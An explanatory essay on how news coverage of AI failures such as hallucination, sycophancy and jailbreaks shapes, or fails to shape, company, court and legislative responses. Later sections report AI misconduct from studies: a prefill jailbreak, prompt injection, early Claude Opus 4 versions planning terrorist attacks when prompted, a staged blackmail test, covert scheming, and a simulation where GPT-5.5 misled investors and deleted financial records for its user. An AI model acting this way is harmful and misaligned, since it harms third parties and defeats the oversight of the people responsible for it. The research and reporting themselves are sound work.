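# How news coverage of AI failures affects laboratories, laws and lawsuits

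## AI failures, news frames and what counts as influence

News stories about artificial intelligence often report that a chatbot has gone wrong. A chatbot is a program that answers in ordinary language, and current ones run on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. These stories describe very different events. One chatbot cites a court case that does not exist, another tells a man that his poor business plan is brilliant, and a third gives a user instructions that its maker trained it to withhold. These are separate failure modes, each with its own cause and remedy, so making a model less flattering will not by itself stop it from inventing court cases.

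Reporters decide which of these failures to cover, what to call them, and whether to treat several of them as one problem. Companies may then change products, judges rule, and legislators pass laws, but the order of events doesn't show that the coverage caused these actions. A company may have found the fault before any reporter did, and a legislator may have already drafted the bill.

### Hallucination, sycophancy and jailbreaks

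A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement produced by a language model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. An invented court citation is the same kind of error, with false content in the correct form.

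Their explanation follows the two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns the statistical patterns of a large body of text. Some facts have no pattern to learn, and a stranger's birthday is one of them. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model fitted to text will make errors on such facts even if the text contains none. The proof compares generating statements with an easier job, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones:

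error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (number of valid answers ÷ number of wrong answers) − δ

Here δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, and it is small after pretraining. The middle term is also tiny for birthdays, since each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. So if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

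The second stage, post-training, turns the raw model into an assistant, and developers often hope that it will remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard tests hinder this. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. They propose changing how the main tests are scored. If a wrong answer lost a point, for example, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded one half. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and their argument moves some responsibility from developers to the field's shared tests. The proof about pretraining does not depend on the argument about tests.

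*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents the statistical explanation alongside a proof that no computable model can avoid hallucination on every possible input, which would make disclosure and management the realistic goals. It also describes a third explanation, in which human raters prefer answers that agree with them and training then rewards agreement over truth, though this is an account of sycophancy.

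Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. For instance, when a user asks why the so-called experts lie about climate change, a sycophantic model supplies reasons for the lying. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy more narrowly, as agreement with a false view that the user has signalled. This definition suggests a way to tell sycophancy from a failure of competence, such as a hallucination, which is to ask the same question with no hint of the user's opinion. An error that persists is a failure of competence, and one that appears only with the hint is sycophancy.

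The "RLHF" of their title is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices as a numerical reward, and developers train the chatbot towards high-reward answers. Shapira and colleagues show that, under light training pressure, the change in agreement is roughly

β × Cov(agreement, reward)

where β is the strength of the pressure and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far agreement and reward rise together. If answers that go along with a false premise earn more on average than answers that correct it, training makes the model more sycophantic. The remedy they derive is a penalty on agreement, subtracted from the reward. Sycophancy is also the fault for which OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, an episode that *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius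 Loops?* (2026) mentions in its review of the research.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) complicates this account. Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models from successive stages of training, using multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B". After pretraining alone, every model already shifted towards the claim, and shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. When the user objected to an answer, the pretrained models largely kept it, while every post-trained version dropped its answers more often than its pretrained parent did. Sycophancy therefore seems to include two behaviours with different origins. Shapira and colleagues designed their penalty to stop sycophancy from rising above the pretrained model's level, so it would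 not remove the deference already present at that level. The tested models had only seven or eight billion parameters, and the largest commercial chatbots may behave differently.

Researchers do not use the word "sycophancy" consistently either, so journalists who use it loosely are not departing from a settled scientific meaning. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) cites two authors who replaced the word with "agreeableness bias" between the August and October 2024 drafts of a paper.

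A jailbreak is a user's deliberate attempt to make a model produce what its safeguards should block. For example, a user who is refused help breaking into someone's email account might reword the request and get the help. The user wants the bad output, whereas a hallucination or a flattering answer misleads the user. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) reports earlier research that traced jailbreaks to a conflict between training a model to carry out tasks and training it to refuse some of them, and to safety training that does not cover every area in which the model is capable. Broader safety training and monitoring of use are the natural remedies, but they work only while the developer controls the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can strip the safeguards from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and that the developer cannot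 recall the copies.

These failure modes partly overlap. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats sycophancy and jailbreaks as one kind of fault, in which the wording around a request changes an answer that should have stayed the same. It addresses both by training the model to respond to the altered prompt as it does to the plain one. This training would not help with Kalai's birthday, because the model already gets the plain question wrong.

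### Frames, agendas and focusing events

Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more noticeable in a text to promote a particular reading of it. In his account, a frame does up to four things: it defines a problem, identifies its cause, passes a moral judgement and suggests a remedy. His example was American foreign news during the cold war, which presented civil wars abroad as the problem, identified communist rebels as the cause, condemned their atheistic aggression and suggested supporting the other side.

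Suppose a lawyer files a brief that cites four cases a chatbot made up. Here are two invented headlines about it, with the interpretation each one encourages.

| | "AI chatbot fabricates court cases, misleading lawyer" | "Lawyer files fake cases after failing to check chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | An unreliable product | Careless legal work |
| Cause | The software | The lawyer |
| Moral judgement | The developer released something unfit for use | The lawyer neglected a professional duty |
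| Remedy | Testing, warnings or liability for the developer | Sanctions, or a court rule on checking citations |

Both headlines are accurate, but they only imply most of what the table lists. This is normal, since Entman notes that a single text may perform only some of the four functions. He also considers what a frame leaves out as important as what it includes. Neither headline would lead a reader to the remedy Kalai and colleagues propose, which is to change how researchers score tests.

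The best-known evidence that such differences matter comes from an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman describes. Subjects chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the option with a certain outcome was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when it was described as leaving 400 to die. The effect is very large, but the survey question supplied nearly everything the subjects knew about the matter. Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced readers, because they bring their own ideas.

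A name can carry a frame by itself. Entman takes this point from the sociologist William Gamson, whose example was "affirmative action". Once people accept a term, anyone who uses a different one risks losing credibility or confusing the audience. "Hallucination" is now such a term. Kalai and colleagues object that the error is fundamentally different from human hallucination, but they use the word throughout their paper, including in the title.

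Framing concerns how people understand an issue. Agenda-setting is the effect of coverage on which issues people and officials consider important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw proposed the idea in 1972, after studying voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They argued that readers judge an issue's importance partly by the amount and position of its newspaper coverage. The problems voters ranked highest were the ones the media covered most. This match does not show whether coverage influenced voters or the reverse, since editors may cover what readers already worry about. In 1982, *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* still described the evidence as mixed, and used experiments to test the idea.

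*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) applied both ideas to AI coverage in six countries. Among American outlets, it found that right-leaning ones gave most prominence to malicious uses of AI, while left-leaning ones gave most prominence to social, economic and environmental harm. Their audiences may therefore be receiving different agendas, but the study analyzed only the articles and did not measure what readers thought afterward.

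A single event can sometimes have as much effect as months of coverage. In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events, which are sudden harms that draw the attention of citizens and policymakers to a problem and often lead them to demand solutions. The attention does not always produce a new policy, and his book covers failures as well as successes. Some AI failures fit this pattern better than others. A fake citation in a court filing is tied to a date, a judge and a lawyer, while sycophancy is spread thinly over millions of conversations and produces no comparable event until someone is visibly harmed.

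### From an event to a response

Together, these ideas suggest a chain of events. An AI system fails, reporters select that failure from many others, and they or their sources name it. Later stories may use the same name for different failures, which creates a public category, a label used in news and politics that can cover several failure modes. A company, court or legislature then responds, perhaps to the category rather than the original fault. Merging failures in this way can lead to a poor remedy, because a rule written for the category may suit only one of the faults it covers.

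The chain of influence can start before any journalist is involved. Shaffer Shane (2023), in *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'*, argues that people make AI incidents as well as find them. In September 2020 a Twitter user posted two long images, each with Barack Obama's face at one end and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell's at the other. Twitter's automatic cropping tool could show only one face in each preview, and both times it showed McConnell's. Other users copied the format, some with characters from *The Simpsons*, and journalists put screenshots of the posts into their stories. Twitter then abandoned the tool and conceded that it should not have used any algorithm to decide how to crop images. The software's failure became an incident because someone devised a demonstration that strangers could repeat and a newspaper could print.

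Allaham and colleagues point out that many of the sources in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms, are newspaper articles. A rise in its entries may therefore reflect more failures, more reporting, or both, which makes it hard to use the database as a separate record of events to compare with the news.

### Three tests of influence

A claim that coverage changed what a company, court or legislature did should pass three tests.

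1. Timing: the coverage came before the response, and before serious work on the response began.
2. Wording: the response cites the coverage, or adopts language that the coverage introduced.
3. Rival causes: no other cause explains the response as well.

Timing is the easiest kind of evidence to check but also the weakest, because almost any law about a widely used product will follow some news story about it. Finding that a response began before a story is more informative, because it rules out that story as the origin, although later coverage could still have sped up the work.

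Wording that a law shares with news coverage is better evidence of influence when the words originated in the news. A statute that mentions "hallucination" may have taken the term from researchers' technical papers. "AI psychosis" would be stronger evidence if it appeared in a bill, because it is a news term, not a diagnosis, for delusions or breakdowns that follow heavy chatbot use. Even a legislator who cites a newspaper story may have acted because of it or may have picked it afterwards to defend an existing bill.

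Most claims that news coverage influenced a response are hard to prove because other causes can produce the same response. These include lawsuits, internal testing, user complaints, academic research, lobbying and the failure itself. If a regulator hears of a death from the family and from a newspaper in the same week, the death may have led to the same decision without the coverage. The most useful comparison is with a similar failure that received little coverage, if one can be found.

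The timing of events around Twitter's cropping tool supports a claim of influence, because posts and news stories exposed the feature before the company dropped it. The wording is less helpful, because some of it passed from the industry to the public. Shaffer Shane observes that users presented their posts as a "test", the technology industry's own word. The obvious rival cause is the posts themselves, which Twitter's employees could see on their own platform without reading the news. The case is therefore good evidence for the influence of public exposure and much weaker evidence for the influence of the press.

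## Which AI failures become news

The posts about Twitter's cropping tool gave reporters far more to work with than most AI failures do: a picture to print, a famous company to question and two faces that readers knew.

### What makes a failure reportable

Four things make an AI failure more likely to become news: an identifiable victim, a transcript or screenshot, a well-known company and a lawsuit. A victim makes the story about a person as well as a program. A transcript lets reporters quote the chatbot instead of relying on someone's memory. If the company is well known, many readers use the product. A lawsuit can supply the other three, because a complaint names the parties and may quote the chats at length, and it also puts events in order.

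*Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for AI systems that covertly work against their users' wishes, argues that news outlets favour incidents that are novel or emotive, centre on a person, or cause measurable harm such as a death. Many cases of scheming are technical and cause no deaths, so they probably go unreported. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, describes a similar bias towards sudden, alarming events that reach the legal system. Dependence on a chatbot builds up slowly and seldom produces a single event to report.

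Some AI failures are therefore more likely to become news. Fake citations in legal filings leave a court record, and users who jailbreak a model often take a screenshot, since they produced the result on purpose. Sycophancy usually leaves neither kind of evidence.

A failure can still become news when some of the four are missing. In October 2023 a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that AI-made nude images of its female students had circulated among pupils. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) recounts that the police recovered no images and that there was no known developer to blame. But parents were angry, the school and local council had to answer them, and the story reached the British press.

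*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a failure that never becomes news. A credit-scoring model penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. No single borrower can afford to contest it, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

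### Coverage of chatbots and mental health crises

The most detailed evidence on which AI failures become news concerns suicides, delusions and other crises that followed chatbot use. For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) searched Google News for articles that combined a chatbot term, such as "ChatGPT" or "AI companion", with a psychiatric one, such as "suicide", "delusion" or "AI psychosis". They used a private browser window to limit personalised results and screened the first 100 results of each query. They included English and French articles that described a specific case and were published in or after November 2022 by an outlet with editorial oversight.

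Of 214 articles, 71 qualified, covering 36 cases. Two coders read each article and recorded its description of the person, the chatbot, the outcome and the cause. They did not check the stories against medical or court records, because the study was about the coverage, not the events.

The coders left some fields blank, so the main results have different denominators. The last column below shows how far each share would fall if every blank meant "no".

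| What the article contained | Articles | Share of coded articles | Share of all 71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suicide death as the outcome | 35 of 61 | 57% | 49% |
| Chat logs or screenshots as the evidence | 34 of 61 | 56% | 48% |
| Police or medical records as the evidence | 1 of 61 | 2% | 1% |
| A lawsuit | 42 of 45 | 93% | 59% |
| A call for regulation | 51 of 60 | 85% | 72% |
| An alternative explanation | 4 of 61 | 7% | 6% |

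Deaths were especially common in stories about minors. Among articles with a known outcome, 19 of the 21 about minors described a death, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults aged 18 to 64. ChatGPT appeared in 51 articles. Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play characters, appeared in ten, all about minors.

Chung and colleagues had expected many articles to use causal language stronger than their evidence, but most were more careful. The coders found "alleged" to be the main causal wording in 33 of 61 articles and "caused" in only five. However, 45 of 61 articles gave the chatbot's behaviour as the main cause, and only 4 of all 71 acknowledged that something else might explain the crisis. More than half did not report whether the person had a history of mental illness.

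Lawsuits may explain much of this pattern. Chung and colleagues suggest that litigation makes some cases more visible because it gives journalists a narrative, named parties and documents such as chat transcripts. Fatal cases are also more likely to lead to legal action. A man who recovers after a week in hospital may never hire a lawyer or file a complaint, and no reporter may cover his case. If so, deaths dominate the coverage partly because of which families sue. This also makes it harder to argue that coverage led to legal action, because in many of these cases the legal action probably came first.

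The percentages count articles, although the abstract calls them cases. A death that ten outlets covered therefore counts ten times as much as a hospitalization that one outlet covered. With 71 articles on 36 cases, the 35 articles about suicide could describe anything from a few deaths to 35. Chung and colleagues gave each case its own number, so they could also have reported the results by case.

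The search terms also influenced the results. "Suicide" was in the main query and in two of the five extra ones, and those two named ChatGPT and Character.AI, so it is unsurprising that suicides and these two products came out on top. Although the search allowed articles from November 2022 onward, every article that qualified appeared between 16 September 2025 and 19 January 2026. Google News tends to rank recent stories from popular outlets highly, which may explain why earlier coverage is missing. The study is best read as an account of coverage during those four busy months.

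Missing entries affect the lawsuit figure most. The coders recorded "none mentioned" for three articles and left the field blank for 26. If they usually left it blank when a story contained no lawsuit, the true share of articles mentioning one is nearer 59% than 93%. Missing entries affect the finding on alternative explanations much less, because even if all ten uncoded articles had offered one, the total would be 14 of 71.

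Chung and colleagues describe the articles they kept as standard news reports, yet they classify eight of the 71 as opinion. They excluded opinion pieces that did not discuss a specific case, but a column about a specific death could still qualify. Columnists are freer than reporters to demand new laws, so these eight may have raised the figure for regulation a little.

The largest gap is the number of users. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that they lack this figure and so cannot show how common these crises are. They nevertheless conclude that severe outcomes appear rare, which 36 cases from a news search cannot establish either. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That would be about 1.3 million people a week, based on the roughly 850 million weekly users that Mengesha and colleagues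 give for that December. This figure does not measure harm, since most of these people presumably had such thoughts for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, but it does show that the 36 news cases could be a very small part of the subject.

### What different outlets stress

Suicides linked to chatbots are a small part of AI news. A six-country study by Allaham and colleagues covered 12,385 articles from January 2022 to October 2024 and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the harms they described into seven categories. Over-reliance, unsafe use and loss of human agency formed the smallest category, at about 9% of articles. Misinformation, which includes complaints about hallucination, ranged from 15% of articles in Israel to 22% in Australia. Economic, social and environmental harms accounted for 45% of articles in South Africa but 25% in Israel.

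In the United States, an outlet's political leaning affected which victims it wrote about. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 25% of those from left-leaning ones. Right-leaning outlets wrote about Google's Gemini portraying America's founding fathers as people of colour, and about chatbots biased against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match.

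*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) classified the risks mentioned in a wider sample of 16,312 articles from 27 countries. Societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation, appeared in 51% of articles, and legal and rights-related risks in 33%. Cognitive risks, which include emotional harm and over-reliance on AI, appeared in 14%, threats to human existence in 7% and environmental harm in 2%. The top two categories were the same in all six regions. The study suggests this may be because journalists everywhere share similar ideas of what is newsworthy, or because the technology industry influences coverage everywhere.

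The sample may have produced some of this agreement. It contains only free-to-read English-language articles, and none from Latin America. The sorting was also rougher than in the six-country study. GPT-4o matched the human coders poorly on some categories, and the team dropped those from the analysis. Both studies drew on the same news index for the same period, so they don't independently confirm each other.

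Right-leaning American outlets gave the least attention to socioeconomic and environmental risks in the six-country study, but right-leaning North American outlets gave the most attention to societal risks in the 27-country study. This apparent conflict probably arises because the 27-country study counts political manipulation as a societal risk, while the six-country study counts it as malicious use. A claim that one side of politics ignores some kind of AI risk can therefore depend on how the researcher defines that kind of risk.

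Both samples end in October 2024, almost a year before the first article in Chung and colleagues' sample, so they can't show whether stories about suicide and delusion have since moved emotional harm up the list.

Failures also compete with successes for coverage. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) analyzed 208 articles about AI in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Grand promises were rare, and complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier promises were more common. The tone was cautious but not hostile. Benefits dominated in 46% of articles and drawbacks in 37%. Just over half mentioned technical shortcomings, but only five mentioned mass job losses.

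These articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so they do not show how the press has covered chatbots since. Benefits dominated in 71% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product, but in only 12% of those that quoted only outsiders or nobody. It is uncertain whether the sources shaped the stories, because a reporter who already has a critical story will look for critics. Still, the result suggests that lawsuits matter so much to coverage of AI failures because they provide a source outside the company who is willing to talk.

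Nielsen is more critical of the press in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. He reviews earlier research, including a 2018 study of British media in which nearly 60% of articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. In the sample of Vicsek and colleagues, 155 of the 208 articles quoted someone from a company, so businesses supplied much of the material even where journalists treated it cautiously. The three newspapers in the sample are also among the best-staffed in the United States, and smaller outlets may have less time to question a press release.

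### How incident databases inherit the selection

Researchers often count AI failures using incident databases, which contain much of the same news. Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that an event must pass to be included. Someone must notice the harm, recognise AI as the cause and record it. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the report must get into the database, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident. A sudden, dramatic harm to an articulate English-speaking customer passes most of these filters easily, but the postcode penalty in the credit-scoring example could fail nearly all of them.

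The two best-known databases gather their entries differently. Volunteers send articles to the AI Incident Database, where human editors review them. It held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues counted in 2026, and 123 named contributors had made most of the submissions. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that uses language models to pick incidents out of a news feed. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to an incident. The monitor processes articles in four-day windows, so it may record a follow-up story a month later as a new incident.

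The number of articles listed for an incident in the AI Incident Database is a poor guide to how much coverage it received. Richards and colleagues talked to one prolific contributor who stopped adding articles when new ones contained no new information, or when time ran out. They also suspect that the database's many entries on ShotSpotter, a system that police use to locate gunfire, partly reflect the interests of a few editors.

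In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, who run the database, point out that a chatbot with millions of users can mislead thousands of them even if it rarely hallucinates. Editors cannot list every instance, and nobody reports most of them. One hallucination that embarrasses a lawyer may get its own entry while thousands of wrong answers about train times get none.

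For these reasons a count of incidents is not a rate of harm. Roughly,

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms recorded

A rise in the left side of the equation could come from any of the three terms on the right. Only a rise in the middle term would mean that the systems had become more dangerous to use.

In one example, Mengesha and colleagues asked how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among American users who sought support. Matching entries in the OECD monitor rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. Removing duplicates and general articles about the problem left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

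They then estimated the real numbers from user counts and OpenAI's published figures. Over the same two years, relevant conversations tripled from about 4 million to 12 million, while those with a harmful reply rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The estimated share with a harmful reply therefore fell from about 60% to 33%, even though database entries rose almost tenfold.

The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots. They also probably overstate the share of harmful replies, since OpenAI measured its models on deliberately difficult conversations. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty, they gave a 59% chance that risk per conversation had fallen while use grew, a 10% chance that risk had risen, and a 32% chance that there was no clear trend. A steep rise in recorded incidents is therefore compatible with chatbots having become safer,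 though the example doesn't prove that they did.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that constant biases cancel out when a database is compared with itself over time, but the bias in news coverage probably changes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an index of AI incidents for insurers, describes two opposing effects. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, and familiarity makes each failure less newsworthy. The paper suggests that the second effect is probably much larger, which would mean that the databases miss a growing share of incidents.

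Comparisons between companies have a similar weakness. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which matched 1,901 incidents with the risks companies disclose to American investors, warns that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking firms. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, Google's parent. This could mean that OpenAI's products fail more often, that more people use them, or that editors are more willing to run stories about ChatGPT.

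### News as an early warning

Even so, news is often the best source available on AI failures. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents for some systems but does not require authorities to publish them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, apply to a handful of large developers and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, so a single user's suicide would probably fall outside both. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI incidents.

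There is a precedent in medicine, where, as Chung and colleagues note, severe and unusual side effects often come to light in individual case reports before anyone runs a formal study. Reporters, unlike a company's own safety staff, are also free to publish findings that the company would prefer to keep quiet. Allaham and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Investigative journalists helped to expose the scandal.

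This is a good argument for investigating the failures that reach the news. One well-documented case is enough for a warning, though estimating a rate takes a count of users and a fair sample of outcomes. But news coverage picks up deaths far more readily than dependence, and the warning can be slow to arrive. *Scheming in the wild* notes that reports may take months to reach a database. A lack of stories about a fault is therefore weak evidence that the fault is rare.

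Mengesha and colleagues also treat the databases as a minimum count, arguing that actual harm cannot be lower than what is on record. This reasoning holds better for some harms than for others. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms, and Paeth and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to know whether a harm would have happened without the AI system. For example, a chat log can show that a chatbot encouraged someone to self-harm without showing that the person would otherwise have lived.

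## How technical terms change meaning in the news

Reporters covering an AI failure often take a term for it from researchers or the company involved, and the term's meaning can change in the news. "Hallucination" has come to cover many faults beyond its original meaning, and calling a failure a "jailbreak" tends to put the blame on the user. In 2025, several headlines reported a staged "blackmail" test as though someone had received a real threat.

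### Hallucination

In computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images, "hallucination" at first meant something useful. A program that enlarges a blurred photograph has to invent detail the camera never recorded, and researchers called this hallucination. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) dates one of the early uses to 2000, though a doctoral thesis had used the word in 1986.

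Researchers in machine translation gave "hallucination" a negative meaning. By 2017 they were complaining of output that read fluently but had nothing to do with the sentence it was supposed to translate. In this sense a hallucination is a mismatch between the output and a source, so a program that accurately summarises a false article has not hallucinated. This definition was awkward for chatbots, because people usually ask them questions without providing a source. By 2021 some researchers were defining hallucination as producing false statements.

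Companies were using the word "hallucination" in public before ChatGPT made it famous. When Meta released the chatbot BlenderBot 2 in July 2021, the company warned of hallucinations, which it defined as "confident statements that are not true". In November 2022, Meta put a similar warning on the output of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, and withdrew the model two days later. ChatGPT came out at the end of that month. So reporters spread the term but did not coin it, and researchers had already changed its meaning from a technique to a fault.

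The term "AI hallucination" spread quickly among researchers too. Maleki and colleagues searched 14 databases for papers published between January 2013 and October 2023. Of 3,753 matching records, 333 defined the term. Before ChatGPT, nearly all the definitions came from computer science. About 280 of the 333 seem to date from the first nine months of 2023, because the list is ordered by year and the 2023 entries begin at number 52. About half the definitions concerned academic work or health.

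Some definitions of hallucination require the output to contradict or go beyond a given source. Others require only a false statement, and one from 2022 covers any unintended and irrelevant text. A few attribute mental states to the model. One says the model falsely believes its own claims, and another calls hallucination a distortion of perception. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that researchers still have no agreed definition, and that most papers on the subject measure a single, undifferentiated error rate.

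The press in 2023 did not clearly use "hallucination" more loosely than AI researchers did. Among the five articles that Maleki and colleagues list, CNBC used the word for invented information that a model presents as fact, and CNN used it for a tendency to make things up. Both uses are close to what many researchers meant. The exception was a Forbes article that applied "AI hallucination" to people with unrealistic ideas about building a machine with general, humanlike intelligence. OpenAI also stretched the term in May 2023, when it used "hallucinations" for a model's logical mistakes, which are failures of reasoning rather than invented facts. Dictionary.com noted a 46% rise in searches for "hallucinate" over the year, and Cambridge added the AI sense to its dictionary.

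The word "hallucination" now also covers faults that an early translation researcher would have classified differently. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) discusses, under the heading of hallucinations, the advice to put glue on pizza, which Google's AI search summaries gave in May 2024. The advice came from a joke on Reddit, which the system repeated quite accurately. Choosing sources better would have prevented this error, but it would not stop a model from inventing a stranger's birthday when it has no source.

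### Confabulation, fabrication or error

Critics have objected to "hallucination" on several grounds. In a psychiatric paper cited by Maleki and colleagues, Østergaard and a co-author argue that models cannot misperceive anything because they have no senses. They also argue that the metaphor adds to the stigma of schizophrenia by tying a mental symptom to a defect in a machine. An article from United Nations University argues that the word makes a company's defective product sound like a charming human quirk and so "lets developers and companies off the hook".

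Writers have proposed many replacements. The table gives the ordinary implications of the main ones.

| Word | Implied cause | Where blame tends to fall |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model perceived something that was not there | On the model, as if it were ill |
| Confabulation | The model filled a gap without meaning to deceive | On nobody |
| Fabrication | Someone or something made the content up | On whoever seems to have made it up |
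| Error | The product gave a wrong output | On the maker, or on nobody if errors are normal |
| Bullshit | The model produces text without regard to truth | On those who built it or relied on it |

"Confabulation" fits the invented birthday because it means a false account that fills a gap in knowledge, with no intent to deceive. But it is also a clinical term, so replacing "hallucination" with it does little to reduce stigma. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* points out that "confabulation" covers only one type of error, and keeps "hallucination" as the general name.

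"Fabrication" has more support. In a survey that the same paper cites, about 40% of researchers preferred it, and Maleki and colleagues recommend "fact fabrication". But in everyday English, fabricating evidence means making it up on purpose. If a newspaper reports that a lawyer filed fabricated cases, many readers will assume the lawyer made them up.

Usama Fayyad, a computer scientist, argues for "error" instead of "hallucination" in Northeastern University's *What are AI chatbots actually doing when they ‘hallucinate’?* He would say that "the model made an error, and we understand that these models make errors". This wording avoids describing the model in psychological terms, but a company could use the second half of the sentence as an excuse just as easily as it could use "hallucination". "Error" is also too broad to identify what needs fixing.

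The case for the term "bullshit" rests on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's use of it to mean speech that is indifferent to truth. The Scientific American opinion article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* warns that treating a program as an agent may shift blame away from its users and programmers. The worry is fair, but a bullshitter is also normally a person, so the replacement term brings back some of the problem it was meant to solve.

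"Fabrication" is probably the best of these for a citation to a case that does not exist, if the sentence makes clear that the chatbot produced it. "Error" will do for the pizza advice. Neither word identifies the cause, which a reporter has to explain in any case. The public may never have shared the researchers' meaning of "hallucination". *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes an audit of 103 papers and a survey of 171 practitioners that found a gap between how researchers define hallucination and how the people affected experience it.

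### Jailbreaks and requests that needed no bypass

"Jailbreak" came to AI from smartphones, whose owners jailbroke them to install software that Apple had not approved. The word implies that a user deliberately defeated a safeguard, which is often true. But safeguards also fail when a user simply asks for something harmful and gets it, and calling that a jailbreak blames the user for a weakness in the product.

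Anthropic reported jailbreaks and excessive deference to instructions under separate headings in its system card for Claude Opus 4, the report on testing that it published with the model in May 2025. It found that jailbreaks could work on the model "with effort". In one method, a prefill attack, the attacker writes the beginning of a harmful answer and leaves the model to continue it. Early versions of the model also deferred too readily to system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, even when these asked for harmful behaviour. Those versions would readily plan terrorist attacks when prompted. Anthropic addressed this partly by restoring a training dataset it had accidentally left out.

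Calling the second fault a jailbreak would blame whoever wrote the prompt for a gap in Anthropic's training. *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (Nolan, 2025) avoids this. According to the summary at the top of the Fortune article, early versions "complied with dangerous requests when guided by harmful system prompts". "Complied" assigns some of the fault to the model, and "guided by" assigns some to whoever wrote the prompt. The summary does not mention the company's share of the fault, which was the missing dataset.

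A prompt injection is a deliberate attack, like a jailbreak, but the user is the victim. An outsider hides instructions in a web page or pop-up, and the model reads them while working for the user. Anthropic's tests included around 600 such scenarios, and Claude Opus 4 scored 71% for preventing the attacks without extra safeguards and 89% with them.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which Marcus, a fictional founder closing his start-up, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to tell investors that $180,000 remained to be shared out. The company's files showed a $35,000 transfer to Marcus himself, and his lawyer had told him not to send any notice until she had approved the figure. GPT-5.5 sent notices to all 11 investors, drafted a reply to a suspicious investor that left out the transfer, and then deleted the transfer from the records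 at Marcus's request. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes. Marcus is plainly to blame, as Lynch and colleagues note, but he used no trick to get around the model's safeguards, so their term "harmful compliance" is more accurate than "jailbreak".

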